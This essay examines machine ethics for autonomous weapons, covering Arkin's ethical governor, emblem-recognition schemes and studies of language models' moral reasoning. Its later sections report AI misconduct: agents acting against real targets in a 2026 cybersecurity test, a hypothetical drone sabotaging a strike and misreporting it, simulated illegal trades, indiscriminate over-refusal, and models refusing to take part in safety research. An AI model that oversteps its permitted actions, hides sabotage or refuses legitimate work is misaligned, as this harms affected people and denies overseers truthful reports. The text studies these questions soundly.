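This calculation assumes that the operator and the weapon fail independently, so the scheme may be less robust than it looks. Dust can hide a sign from both. Many military sensors work in infrared, where a painted red cross may not show up. If the operator and the weapon both depend on such a sensor, *m* will be highest for the sites the operator misses. The calculation also covers only what the machine can recognise. It can't recognise the taxi driver as someone to spare, so his *m* is 1 and any extra carelessness adds to his risk.

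*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes a deeper form of carelessness, in which leaders use a machine's output as "moral insulation" and no longer feel that the killing is theirs. It recommends reasserting the responsibility of human commanders instead of developing ethical frameworks for machines. Galliott and Scholz had already listed complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of their scheme in 2020. Their guidelines make commanders, developers and defence departments accountable for these weapons, and call for military training and a record of each transfer of responsibility. Training is more likely than records to prevent a wrongful strike, though records would help an inquiry afterwards.

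### What engineers have built

The closest descendant of minimally-just AI is Athena AI, an Australian system whose developers drew on the idea from the start of the project in 2018. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) explains that Athena looks for civilians, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender. Lawyers, philosophers and other experts helped the team write a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. But Athena only alerts an operator that a person or object is off limits. It doesn't stop the weapon, so a tired or careless operator can ignore the alert. The American research organisation CNA likewise suggests using emblem recognition to alert the operator or the chain of command.

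No army appears to have announced a weapon that cancels its own attack when it sees a protected emblem. Galliott and Scholz hoped this capability would become a recommended standard in the legal reviews that the First Additional Protocol requires for new weapons. According to Just Security, in 2026 the US Department of Defense still did not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and its testing did not cover protected emblems. Just Security calls for a pass-or-fail test in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. That would test the software that proposes targets, but it would not enable the weapon to cancel its own attack.

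## Weapons that reason over encoded rules: Arkin's ethical governor

Minimally-just AI can only cancel an attack that people have ordered. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is for weapons that propose their own attacks, so it needs rules about when to fire as well as when to hold back. Arkin built the 2009 prototype at Georgia Tech with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, with funding from the US Army Research Office. In the project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described the aim as an artificial "conscience" that would limit what a robot could do.

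The ethical governor is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine to keep it running within safe limits. As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the software sits between the part of the robot that chooses an action and the hardware that carries it out, and every lethal action has to pass through it.

### Constraints and evidence

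The drone's control software proposes a response, *ρ*, to the situation it is in. Let *E* be the set of lethal responses that the rules permit. For any lethal response, the governor *G* does one of two things:

- *G*(*ρ*) = *ρ* if *ρ* is in *E*
- *G*(*ρ*) = ø if *ρ* is not in *E*

The symbol ø stands for the null response, in which the drone doesn't fire and carries on with its mission. The governor also reports which rule the attack would have broken, so that the planning software or a commander can try something else. In the later description by Arkin and colleagues, the governor can also substitute a response that the rules allow.

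Each rule is a small record called a constraint. One of the prototype's constraints protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the alternative is an obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
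| Classification | The principle it belongs to, such as discrimination or proportionality, which sets the order of checking |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The software evaluates the logical form, which doesn't quite match the description written for people. The description protects the property itself, while the formula rules out any target near it, so somebody has to decide how many metres count as near. The prototype treated hospitals differently, allowing an attack on a nearby convoy as long as the blast missed the building. The programmer made both choices, which may be reasonable but don't come from the treaties.

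The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. The long-term store holds prohibitions from the law of war, which seldom change, and altering them requires special permission from two people. The short-term store holds the rules of engagement for one mission, which can include obligations as well as prohibitions, so a duty to attack can come only from those rules.

The governor can apply a constraint only to facts expressed in the same vocabulary as the constraint. An evidence generator takes in the sensor data, the proposed attack and the mission's boundaries, and produces statements such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It posts them on a shared "blackboard", where the rule-checking software reads them. The governor regenerates these statements each time the control software proposes an action, so an attack that was permissible a moment ago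 can become forbidden.

Identification is never certain, so the drone gives each object it detects a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty value *λ*. Before the mission, people set a threshold *τ* for each class, and the drone may treat an object as a target only if *λ* reaches *τ*. If it doesn't, the drone could move to get a better look. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) uses a similar limit in a hypothetical weapons case, where the rules of engagement require a classifier with an overall accuracy of at least 88 per cent. That figure measures the classifier's past performance on known targets, whereas *λ* applies to a single detected object. Even if the certainty values are accurate, people who set a threshold of 0.9 accept up to a one-in-ten chance that the drone has misidentified the object.

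### The order of the checks

The governor runs through its checks in a fixed order:

1. People have authorised the drone to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility.
2. The drone has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. Every active prohibition is false. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a noncombatant and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
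4. At least one active obligation is true, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
5. There is a weapon and a release position that would keep collateral damage within the limit for this target.

If any check fails, the drone does not fire. Where *C*ꜰ is the set of prohibitions, *C*ᴏ the set of obligations, *D* the expected collateral damage and *L*(*N*) the most damage allowed at necessity level *N*, the last four checks amount to:

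*λ* ≥ *τ*, no *c* ∈ *C*ꜰ is true, some *c* ∈ *C*ᴏ is true, and *D* ≤ *L*(*N*)

The requirement of an obligation is unusual. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan write that "permissibility alone is inadequate", so a robot should not kill merely because no rule forbids it. The requirement protects a lone enemy soldier whom the orders do not mention, but it also leaves the drone no discretion to hold fire once an obligation applies and the expected harm is within the limit. A soldier might spare the same convoy out of honour, or because the victims' relatives would take up arms, but the algorithm has no step for weighing such reasons.

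In its last check, the governor searches for an acceptable weapon and release position. It starts with the most effective weapon and tests every position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, such as one where the blast would damage a hospital. For the rest, it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then compares that total with the limit for the target's military necessity, which runs from 1 to 5 in the prototype. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the best position is over the limit, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If every weapon fails, it blocks the attack.

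### Double intention

Arkin based this search on Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which revises an older doctrine from Catholic theology called double effect. Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, sets out the four conditions under which the older doctrine permits an act that will foreseeably harm innocent people:

- the act is permissible in itself;
- the person intends only the good effect;
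- the harm is not a means to the good effect;
- the harm is in proportion to the good.

A commander who bombs the convoy and expects the taxi driver to die can meet all four conditions. She is attacking a military target, doesn't want the driver dead and gains nothing from his death, so only proportion remains in question. Gould objects that the doctrine's emphasis on intention permits too much, because the commander could satisfy it without doing anything to save the driver.

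Double intention would also require her to reduce the danger to him as far as possible, accepting some risk to herself. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, Luban (2011) treats the risks that soldiers must take for civilians as a central implication of Walzer's argument. Walzer gave no formula for how much risk they must take.

The governor's search for a better release position is a plausible mechanical version of the aim to reduce harm. A readiness to accept risk for that aim is harder to find in it. A drone has no life to lose, but the side using it could accept a greater chance of losing the drone or missing the convoy. The algorithm considers less effective weapons only after the most effective one has failed, and it accepts a lower chance of success because the limit on collateral damage forces it to, not to save anyone whose death falls within the limit.

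### The convoy case in numbers

The convoy case is one of the prototype's scenarios, and the weapons' chances of success are the prototype's hypothetical values. The certainty values, distances, deaths and limits below are invented to show how the algorithm works.

The drone identifies the convoy with a certainty of 0.96, and the threshold is 0.90. The convoy is inside the kill zone, no prohibition rules it out as a target, and the orders say that the drone must engage enemy convoys. Its military necessity is 2. Suppose that "low" collateral damage means no more than two expected civilian deaths. The drone has a bomb with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy and missiles with a 20 per cent chance. The governor starts with the bomb:

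| Where the bomb lands | Hospital damaged? | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m west of the convoy | Yes | 14 | Blocked by the prohibition on damaging hospitals |
| 50 m north | No | 30, mostly in the apartment building | Over the limit |
| On the convoy | No | 3 | Over the limit |
| 50 m south-east | No | 1, the taxi driver | Chosen |

If the control software had proposed the western point, the governor would have blocked that strike and moved the release point to the south-east. The drone would then have dropped the bomb, probably killing the taxi driver. In the prototype's simulation, the governor similarly found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

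Suppose that a missile would have left the driver unharmed. The governor would still choose the bomb, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position. If the commander had rated the convoy's necessity at 1 instead of 2, the bomb would have failed the test, the governor would have tried a missile, and the driver would have lived. The simulated drone carried four missiles. If their chances were independent, firing all four would destroy the convoy about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. Double intention raises the question of whether to accept that lower chance to spare the driver, but the software skips it. Engineers could fix this by making the governor compare all the weapons before choosing, but somebody would then have to specify how much military success to give up to save a life.

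Suppose that a full bus stops behind the taxi. The best position for the bomb now has 18 expected deaths, and the best for a missile has 5. Both are over the limit, so the governor refuses the attack and informs the operator. If the convoy's necessity rating, which the governor accepts without checking, were 5, the table would allow high collateral damage, and the drone would drop the bomb beside the bus.

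### What the simulations tested

Arkin's team ran the prototype in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulator for robot missions. They made the control software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that there would be attacks for the governor to stop.

In the team's other detailed scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The team based it loosely on a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, determined that the prohibition applied, blocked the attack and reported the reason. This matched the human decision, but the formula contains nothing about mourners, so it would not have protected the same funeral in an open field.

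These runs show that the logic works as designed, but not how often a real drone would attack the wrong people, because the team assumed that the drone could identify its targets. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this accurately in most situations, though they expected robots to surpass people at it eventually. The tests also included no faked surrenders, outdated maps or comparison with human pilots. Arkin, who believes that robots could come to behave better than soldiers, calls the work "very preliminary" in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. The unsolved tasks listed in that paper include turning treaties into something a machine can use and telling combatants from civilians, which together make up most of the problem. Arkin later proposed scoring such weapons before release to address the lack of testing.

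The idea has since spread beyond weapons. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules into limits that software enforces while a robot is working. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies a governor to robots that handle objects. This governor combines a continuous estimate of ethical risk with rule checks.

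### The responsibility advisor and machine guilt

Arkin designed the governor on the assumption that somebody has accepted responsibility for the mission. A second program, the responsibility advisor, obtains that acceptance before launch. It checks the operator's identity and training and lets her choose a mission that her commander has approved. It then shows her each obligation in plain language, along with related cases from the news, and she has to accept each obligation separately. She does the same for any prohibition that has changed since her training, then types her name.

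An operator can also overrule the governor. She can stop an attack immediately and alone, but to make the drone fire when the governor forbids it, she needs a second authorised person. The system would report that override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say that it might be wise to leave out the option to force the drone to fire. They hold that a robot should refuse an unethical order, and 59 per cent of respondents to a survey in the same project agreed that it should have the right to. The typical respondent was a young Western man who liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of public opinion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further than requiring a second person. It proposes that every designated officer must separately approve some kinds of attack, though it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

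The team tested the advisor on two missions, the cemetery case and one based on a video in which an American helicopter crew was told to kill a wounded man. An experimenter logged in as a naive user, and the advisor displayed the right warnings. The test did not establish whether operators would read the warnings or click through them, and the team planned further experiments on whether the advice changed what people did.

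A third component, the ethical adaptor, deals with strikes that go wrong. It keeps a running total called guilt. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. After each strike, the drone compares the collateral damage with its forecast and adds points if the damage was worse. In one simulation, a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building when the drone had predicted no harm. With weights that the team chose arbitrarily, the calculation was:

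0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The 2 is for the two deaths, the 50 and the 25 are for exceeding the permitted casualties and building damage, and 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. The total was high enough to disable the drone's bombs. After a missile strike killed more civilians, guilt reached its maximum of 100 and the adaptor disabled every weapon until an operator intervened or people reviewed the mission.

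The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The adaptor adds points mainly for bad forecasts, so a strike that killed exactly as many civilians as the drone predicted would add none unless a person criticised it. This is a sensible way to detect a drone whose estimates have become unreliable, but it is a poor model of guilt, because a pilot who knew that the taxi driver would die might still feel guilty.

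*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes tracking how far a machine's behaviour drifts over time. The criticism is fair when applied to the governor alone, since it could approve twenty strikes that each kill one civilian. Arkin's adaptor keeps a total across a mission, but it wouldn't catch those strikes either if the drone had predicted every death.

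People therefore control the governor's most important settings. Matthias (2011) builds on this point in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, arguing that the comparison with Watt's governor is misleading because it hides a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine has no reason to want it to run out of control. An army wants to spare civilians but also wants to destroy convoys, and the same army writes the obligations, sets the thresholds and rates the targets. Some critics call such software a smoke-screen. The two-key rules protect the long-term prohibitions from a single careless or ruthless officer, but they don't stop an officer from rating every convoy at 5.

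### Schieman on following the law

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, doubts that anyone can reduce the law of war to a set of separate checks. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he argues that following abstract law looks much easier than it is because people do it without noticing how.

Laws can be specific or very general, and they may require, forbid or allow something. The governor has records for duties and bans but none for permissions. The law also relies on words whose meaning depends on a community's habits. For example, the First Additional Protocol requires forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule could be strict or require almost nothing, depending on what counts as reasonable.

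Schieman calls the remaining difficulty the global reasoning problem. People almost never apply a law by itself, but reconcile it with other laws, past cases and later interpretations. For example, the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". The American army's manual lists this as a ban on assassination and on offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive", although the rule doesn't mention assassination. A programmer who encoded only the original rule would miss this interpretation.

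A rule can also conflict with the purpose of another rule. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Schieman considers these attacks legally justifiable but notes that the reason for protecting ambulances, to help the wounded, seems to apply to the unmarked ones too. A governor with a prohibition on attacking vehicles that display the emblem and an obligation to attack these unmarked ones would detect no conflict, because it could not take the emblem's purpose into account.

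Arkin's design avoids much of this reasoning by always giving prohibitions priority over obligations. Prohibitions on firing can't conflict with one another, since holding fire satisfies them all. The drawback is that the governor, like minimally-just AI, cannot weigh the harm of holding fire. A commander can raise a target's necessity, but this never overrides a prohibition.

Lawyers do the global reasoning beforehand, and the governor receives the results. This works when the lawyers have foreseen the conflict. The arrangement is close to what Wallach and Allen call operational morality, though the governor can combine the lawyers' rules in situations that none of them foresaw.

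Armies may reply that they need a machine only to comply with the law, not to follow it in any deeper sense. Schieman has some sympathy with this but worries, as Graff does, that a machine trained on examples could learn the wrong rule without anyone noticing. The governor does well here because a lawyer can read every constraint. But the term *TargetDiscriminated* in the logical form covers the whole problem of telling a fighter from a farmer. If a neural network makes that distinction, whether the governor applies its constraints to the right facts depends on a component that nobody can read.

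### Explicit, or implicit with more steps?

The governor is arguably an explicit agent because it represents rules, applies them to situations as they arise, and can name the rule behind a refusal. But representing rules explicitly doesn't make its decisions better. The prototype's constraints were in propositional logic, which only combines statements that are true or false. With ten such statements, an engineer could replace all the constraints with a 1,024-row table listing a verdict for every combination. The table would block exactly the same attacks without containing anything that looked like a rule. Lawyers would find the table much harder to check and correct, which is a good reason to prefer the governor.

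The search for a release position is better evidence. The drone calculated its own aim point, 50 metres south-east of the convoy, from the positions of the buildings and the taxi by comparing harm to civilians. At least in this narrow task, it fits Moor's description of an agent that identifies ethically relevant information and finds a resolution to suit the facts.

The governor doesn't itself judge whether the taxi driver's death is excessive, though. One person rated the convoy's importance and another filled in the table of acceptable damage. The governor estimates the deaths and checks them against the limit, much as a cash machine checks a withdrawal. Under Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' test, it isn't implicitly ethical for the rule of proportionality, because it could work perfectly and still cause excessive harm if the table allowed too much damage. It is hardly explicitly ethical either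 if it only looks up the line between acceptable and excessive harm.

The governor is an explicit agent, in a thin sense, when it decides how to reduce the harm of an attack. When it decides whether the attack is worth the harm, it is closer to an implicit agent, because it takes more steps but still applies target ratings and limits that people set. Engineers could give it a higher degree of moral agency by letting it rate targets and set the limits itself, but it would then be choosing how many civilian deaths a convoy is worth, and the commander could no longer look up the answer in a table before launch.

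## Language models as explicit ethical agents

Arkin's governor can apply only the rules and categories that people gave it. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can discuss considerations that nobody listed for it. If a user described the convoy and added that the taxi had a child seat in the back, a good model could probably explain why that mattered. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, recalls in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* mostly dismissing technical work on machine ethics as a waste of time until about 2022. Lazar now thinks the best models probably reason better about morality than the median human.

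Language models seem to fit Moor's third grade, the explicit ethical agent, which works out what should be done in varied situations. On Anderson and Anderson's stricter reading, such an agent must also act on what it knows. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. A person can have either without the other. A weapon needs practical competence, but most of the evidence about language models concerns analytical competence.

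### Performance and competence

A model shows moral performance when it produces morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence when it produces them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that existing tests establish only performance. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that people often prefer a model's moral advice to a human's, but that people who speak of "moral expertise" assume a capacity nobody has yet tested for.

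A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, as Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) explain in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. It is especially hard with language models because their training text includes the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so a good answer to a standard dilemma may be little more than recall.

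Haas and colleagues therefore want tests that use unfamiliar cases and change one detail at a time. Some changes should alter the answer. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. Other changes, such as whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday, should make no difference. Models have failed much easier tests, giving opposite answers to the same question when researchers switched from multiple choice to a short open reply.

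Two drones might both hold fire near a hospital, one because the people inside are sick and cannot flee, and the other because it learned in training that attacks on large white buildings with car parks attract criticism. Their records would be identical until the army sent them somewhere with a field hospital in tents, which the second drone might attack. Moor's definition does not settle whether both are explicit agents, but an army has a practical reason to care about the difference. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that good performance will continue on a large scale.

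*Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) adds a distinction between values and norms. The value problem is to predict the distribution of judgments a population would give on a moral question. The norm problem is to produce a judgment and a justification that validly derives it from the principles of a theory and the relevant features of the case. A model could predict exactly how many Americans would approve of bombing the convoy and still be unable to derive a verdict from the law of war.

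Kierans and colleagues find that most tests measure values, partly because nobody has compiled agreed data on what each moral theory implies. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments. Applying the law of war should be easier to test than applying most moral theories, because states have written the law down, although they left "excessive" undefined. But low scores on such tests need careful interpretation. RIET Lab, which produced the position paper by Kierans and colleagues, tested twelve leading models on applying principles and traced many of the poor results to the required output format and the framing of the task.

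### Noticing what matters

A drone has to detect the taxi before it can weigh the driver's life. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests are written so that the model doesn't have to pick out the morally relevant facts itself. The typical test case leaves out irrelevant details, uses loaded words such as "steal", and ends by asking for a decision.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave six models 12 short cases from published research. Each model had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and identify missing information. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four models beat the human answers at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers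 on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 new cases that had no morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than the lay respondents at finding the relevant facts. The other three models and a group of professional philosophers did about as well as the lay respondents.

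The size of the reversal is easier to judge from the statistical model. Each system gets a score *β*, and the probability that judges prefer system *i* to system *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *e*^*βᵢ* / (*e*^*βᵢ* + *e*^*βⱼ*)

The lay respondents' score is fixed at 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 in the second experiment, so its answers would win about 41 per cent of comparisons with theirs. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in the first experiment, which corresponds to about 58 per cent. The differences are modest, and the judges may have been reacting partly to style. The models are also old now. All the new cases were about personal relationships, so the results provide little direct evidence about combat.

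A much larger follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable. The researchers generated 1,000 cases and compared the features a model listed for each case before and after they added distractions. According to Lazar, a co-author, the lists largely agreed, although a very small model failed badly. But agreement doesn't show that the lists are right, since a model that overlooked the taxi driver in both versions would pass.

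Lazar also acknowledges that whoever condenses a real situation into a few hundred words has already picked out most of what matters in it. A drone would have to do this itself, starting from video. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite EgoNormia, a test with first-person video in which models did far worse than people. Lazar objects that many of its multiple-choice questions had no clear right answer. Lazar's own group has labelled 190 clips for a fairer test, but has no human results for comparison and makes no firm claim about how well models do.

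An army could avoid giving a language model video by having other software describe the scene in words. The model would then depend on that description as the governor depends on its evidence generator. If the description were "one stationary vehicle, south", the model could not infer that the vehicle was a taxi with someone in it, however good its moral reasoning.

### Checklists and answers

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's whole analysis of a dilemma. Philosophers wrote detailed, weighted criteria for each of 1,000 cases, such as whether the answer identifies everyone affected. An automated judge decides which criteria a model's answer meets. Strong models score only about 60 to 75 per cent of the maximum.

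Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. So Zhu and Lazar asked seven models to write checklists for 100 of the cases, and measured how many of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, appeared in the models' checklists. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's checklist | Score for its open-ended answer |
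|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models' checklists also contained many considerations that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar used a model to check the philosophers' criteria against MoReBench's own instructions, and it classified 44 per cent of the criteria as too specific. After models rewrote these in more general terms, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

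Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. They make a good case that models have the relevant knowledge. However, the two Llama models in the table are very small, and one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, listed nearly as many of the philosophers' points as Gemini did, so the checklist task is probably weak evidence of judgment. Zhu and Lazar accept that knowing the considerations differs from organising them into a reasonable answer, and that their method cannot test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

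For a weapon, the gap between the two columns matters more than the first column. GPT-5.4 could list 88 per cent of the points when asked for a list, but it used considerably fewer when asked to assess the case. Some omissions are harmless, since a good answer need not mention everything. Engineers could program a drone to write a checklist before every decision. That would make it less likely to overlook the taxi driver, but the checklist would not determine how much his life should count against the convoy.

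### Stated reasons and actual choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development to study the kind of reasons models give. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those at Stages 3 and 4 about social expectations and rules, and those at Stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and had other language models classify more than 600 answers. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the answers, compared with roughly 20 per cent for people. About half of human reasoning falls in Stage 4.

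Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which models learn the vocabulary of mature moral thought from training without learning to think that way. The models' stage scores alone are weak evidence for this. Developers train models to talk about rights and harm, which is much the same kind of talk that Kohlberg's top stages describe, so the argument may be circular, as the researchers admit. There is also no obvious reason for a machine to pass through the same stages as children.

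More worryingly, some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave principled Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices that fitted Stage 3 or 4 reasoning. But in most models, reasons and choices broadly matched.

A weapon with this split could log a moving account of civilian dignity that had little to do with why it fired. Arkin's governor has an advantage here because the rule it names when it blocks an attack is the rule that blocked it, whereas nothing guarantees this for a language model's explanation. Officers might still find the model more convincing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent language, much as people see faces in clouds.

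### Would the same drone fire twice?

Libert and colleagues leave aside which decisions are right and ask whether a model's decisions are consistent enough to express any policy. They put nine models into three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It can intervene at once or obey its instructions and wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They set four conditions:

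- Stability (*S*): rewording the scenario should not change the decision.
- Monotonicity (*M*): as the stakes rise, the model may change its decision, but it should not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness (*D*): the model should not make opposite decisions from one run to the next.
- Pareto viability (*P*): if everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model should choose it.

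If a model acts in a share *p* of its runs at each level of stakes, decisiveness is the average across levels of

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 1 for a model that always or never acts and 0 for one that acts half the time. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four measures, (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^¼, so a model that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. A negative value of *P* counts as zero.

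No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and success in one job did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on a scenario about a financial firm's data policies. With the stakes held constant, rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the change exceeded 50 points in at least one scenario.

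Suppose two staff officers wrote the same orders for the convoy mission in slightly different words. A drone as unstable as the worst of these cases would attack almost every time under one officer's wording and almost never under the other's, even with the same taxi in the same place. Testers who tried only one version would think the drone was reliable. The setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words can matter as well. In a separate simulation of insider trading, Libert and colleagues found that changing this setting raised DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades from about 5 per cent to 53 per cent.

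Three scenarios with a forced choice are a small sample, and the measures may favour rigidity. Arkin's governor would score perfectly on stability even if its table of acceptable damage were monstrous. Consistency is therefore a minimum requirement, as Libert and colleagues present it. They leave open whether the models have a real policy obscured by noise, which better training might bring out, or no underlying policy. If they have none, armies would have to rely on restrictions outside the model, such as the drone's fixed map.

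Another test by Lazar's group bears more directly on Moor's definition, since an explicit agent should recognise when following a rule would defeat the rule's purpose. The researchers asked models to help people get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and included other cases where refusing was clearly right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok helped with almost everything, including many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. A weapon that treated orders as the GPT models treated rules would carry out unlawful orders. If it were as casual about rules as Grok, a commander could not rely on it when trying to protect a hospital.

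### Judgment and conduct

Tests like these mostly record what models write or choose in invented situations, but one incident in 2026 involved real targets. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test that July. In October, the institute reported that one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on a software project even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

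A weapon with that fault could pass a written examination on the law of war and then bomb the taxi, so testers would have to watch what it did on missions. More training in moral reasoning might not help, because the model could already give the right answer.

A model could also have the opposite fault. If it had ethical doubts about a task, it might deliberately do it badly and hide that. A drone like this might miss a convoy on purpose and report that it had tried to hit it. That could save the taxi driver, but it could also leave the convoy's rockets available for an attack on a village, and the commander would have no way to tell whether the drone missed because of a moral objection or a faulty fuse.

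An army could handle open refusal much more easily than hidden sabotage, since the commander could reconsider the order or give the task to a person. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four earlier models, though two Claude models often refused to take part. So a model's ethical reservations need not lead to concealment.

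Language models have therefore reached part of Moor's third grade. They can identify moral considerations in a far wider range of written cases than the governor can, and they often reach sensible conclusions. The best models qualify as explicit agents if that only requires analysis, but not yet if it also requires acting reliably on the analysis. The governor has very little moral knowledge, but it reliably acts on what it represents.

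Jacob Sparks sets a higher standard in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, arguing that a machine following a built-in moral theory is not yet making moral judgments. It would also have to ask whether it was right to pursue its own aims, including the aim of following that theory. Language models can easily write out that question about a mission, but the UK institute's findings give reason to doubt that the answer would change what they did.

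### What developers said about weapons

Using a language model in a weapon would also bring the developer's moral choices into the decision. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that a company shapes a model's moral discretion beforehand through the principles, labels and thresholds it chooses. An officer can read and change the governor's table of acceptable damage, but she could not do the same with values a company had trained into a model, and she might not know what they were.

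Large developers have taken different positions on the use of their models in weapons. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the American defence department use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that these weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He added that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained soldiers show. Better models and safeguards could therefore remove these objections.

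OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February 2026. The company said it would not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published ruled this out only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. As Horowitz pointed out, American policy does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may exclude little.

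OpenAI also relied on a technical barrier. It would provide its models only through the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That barrier does not apply to models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a modest computer inside a drone.

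## Moral Turing tests

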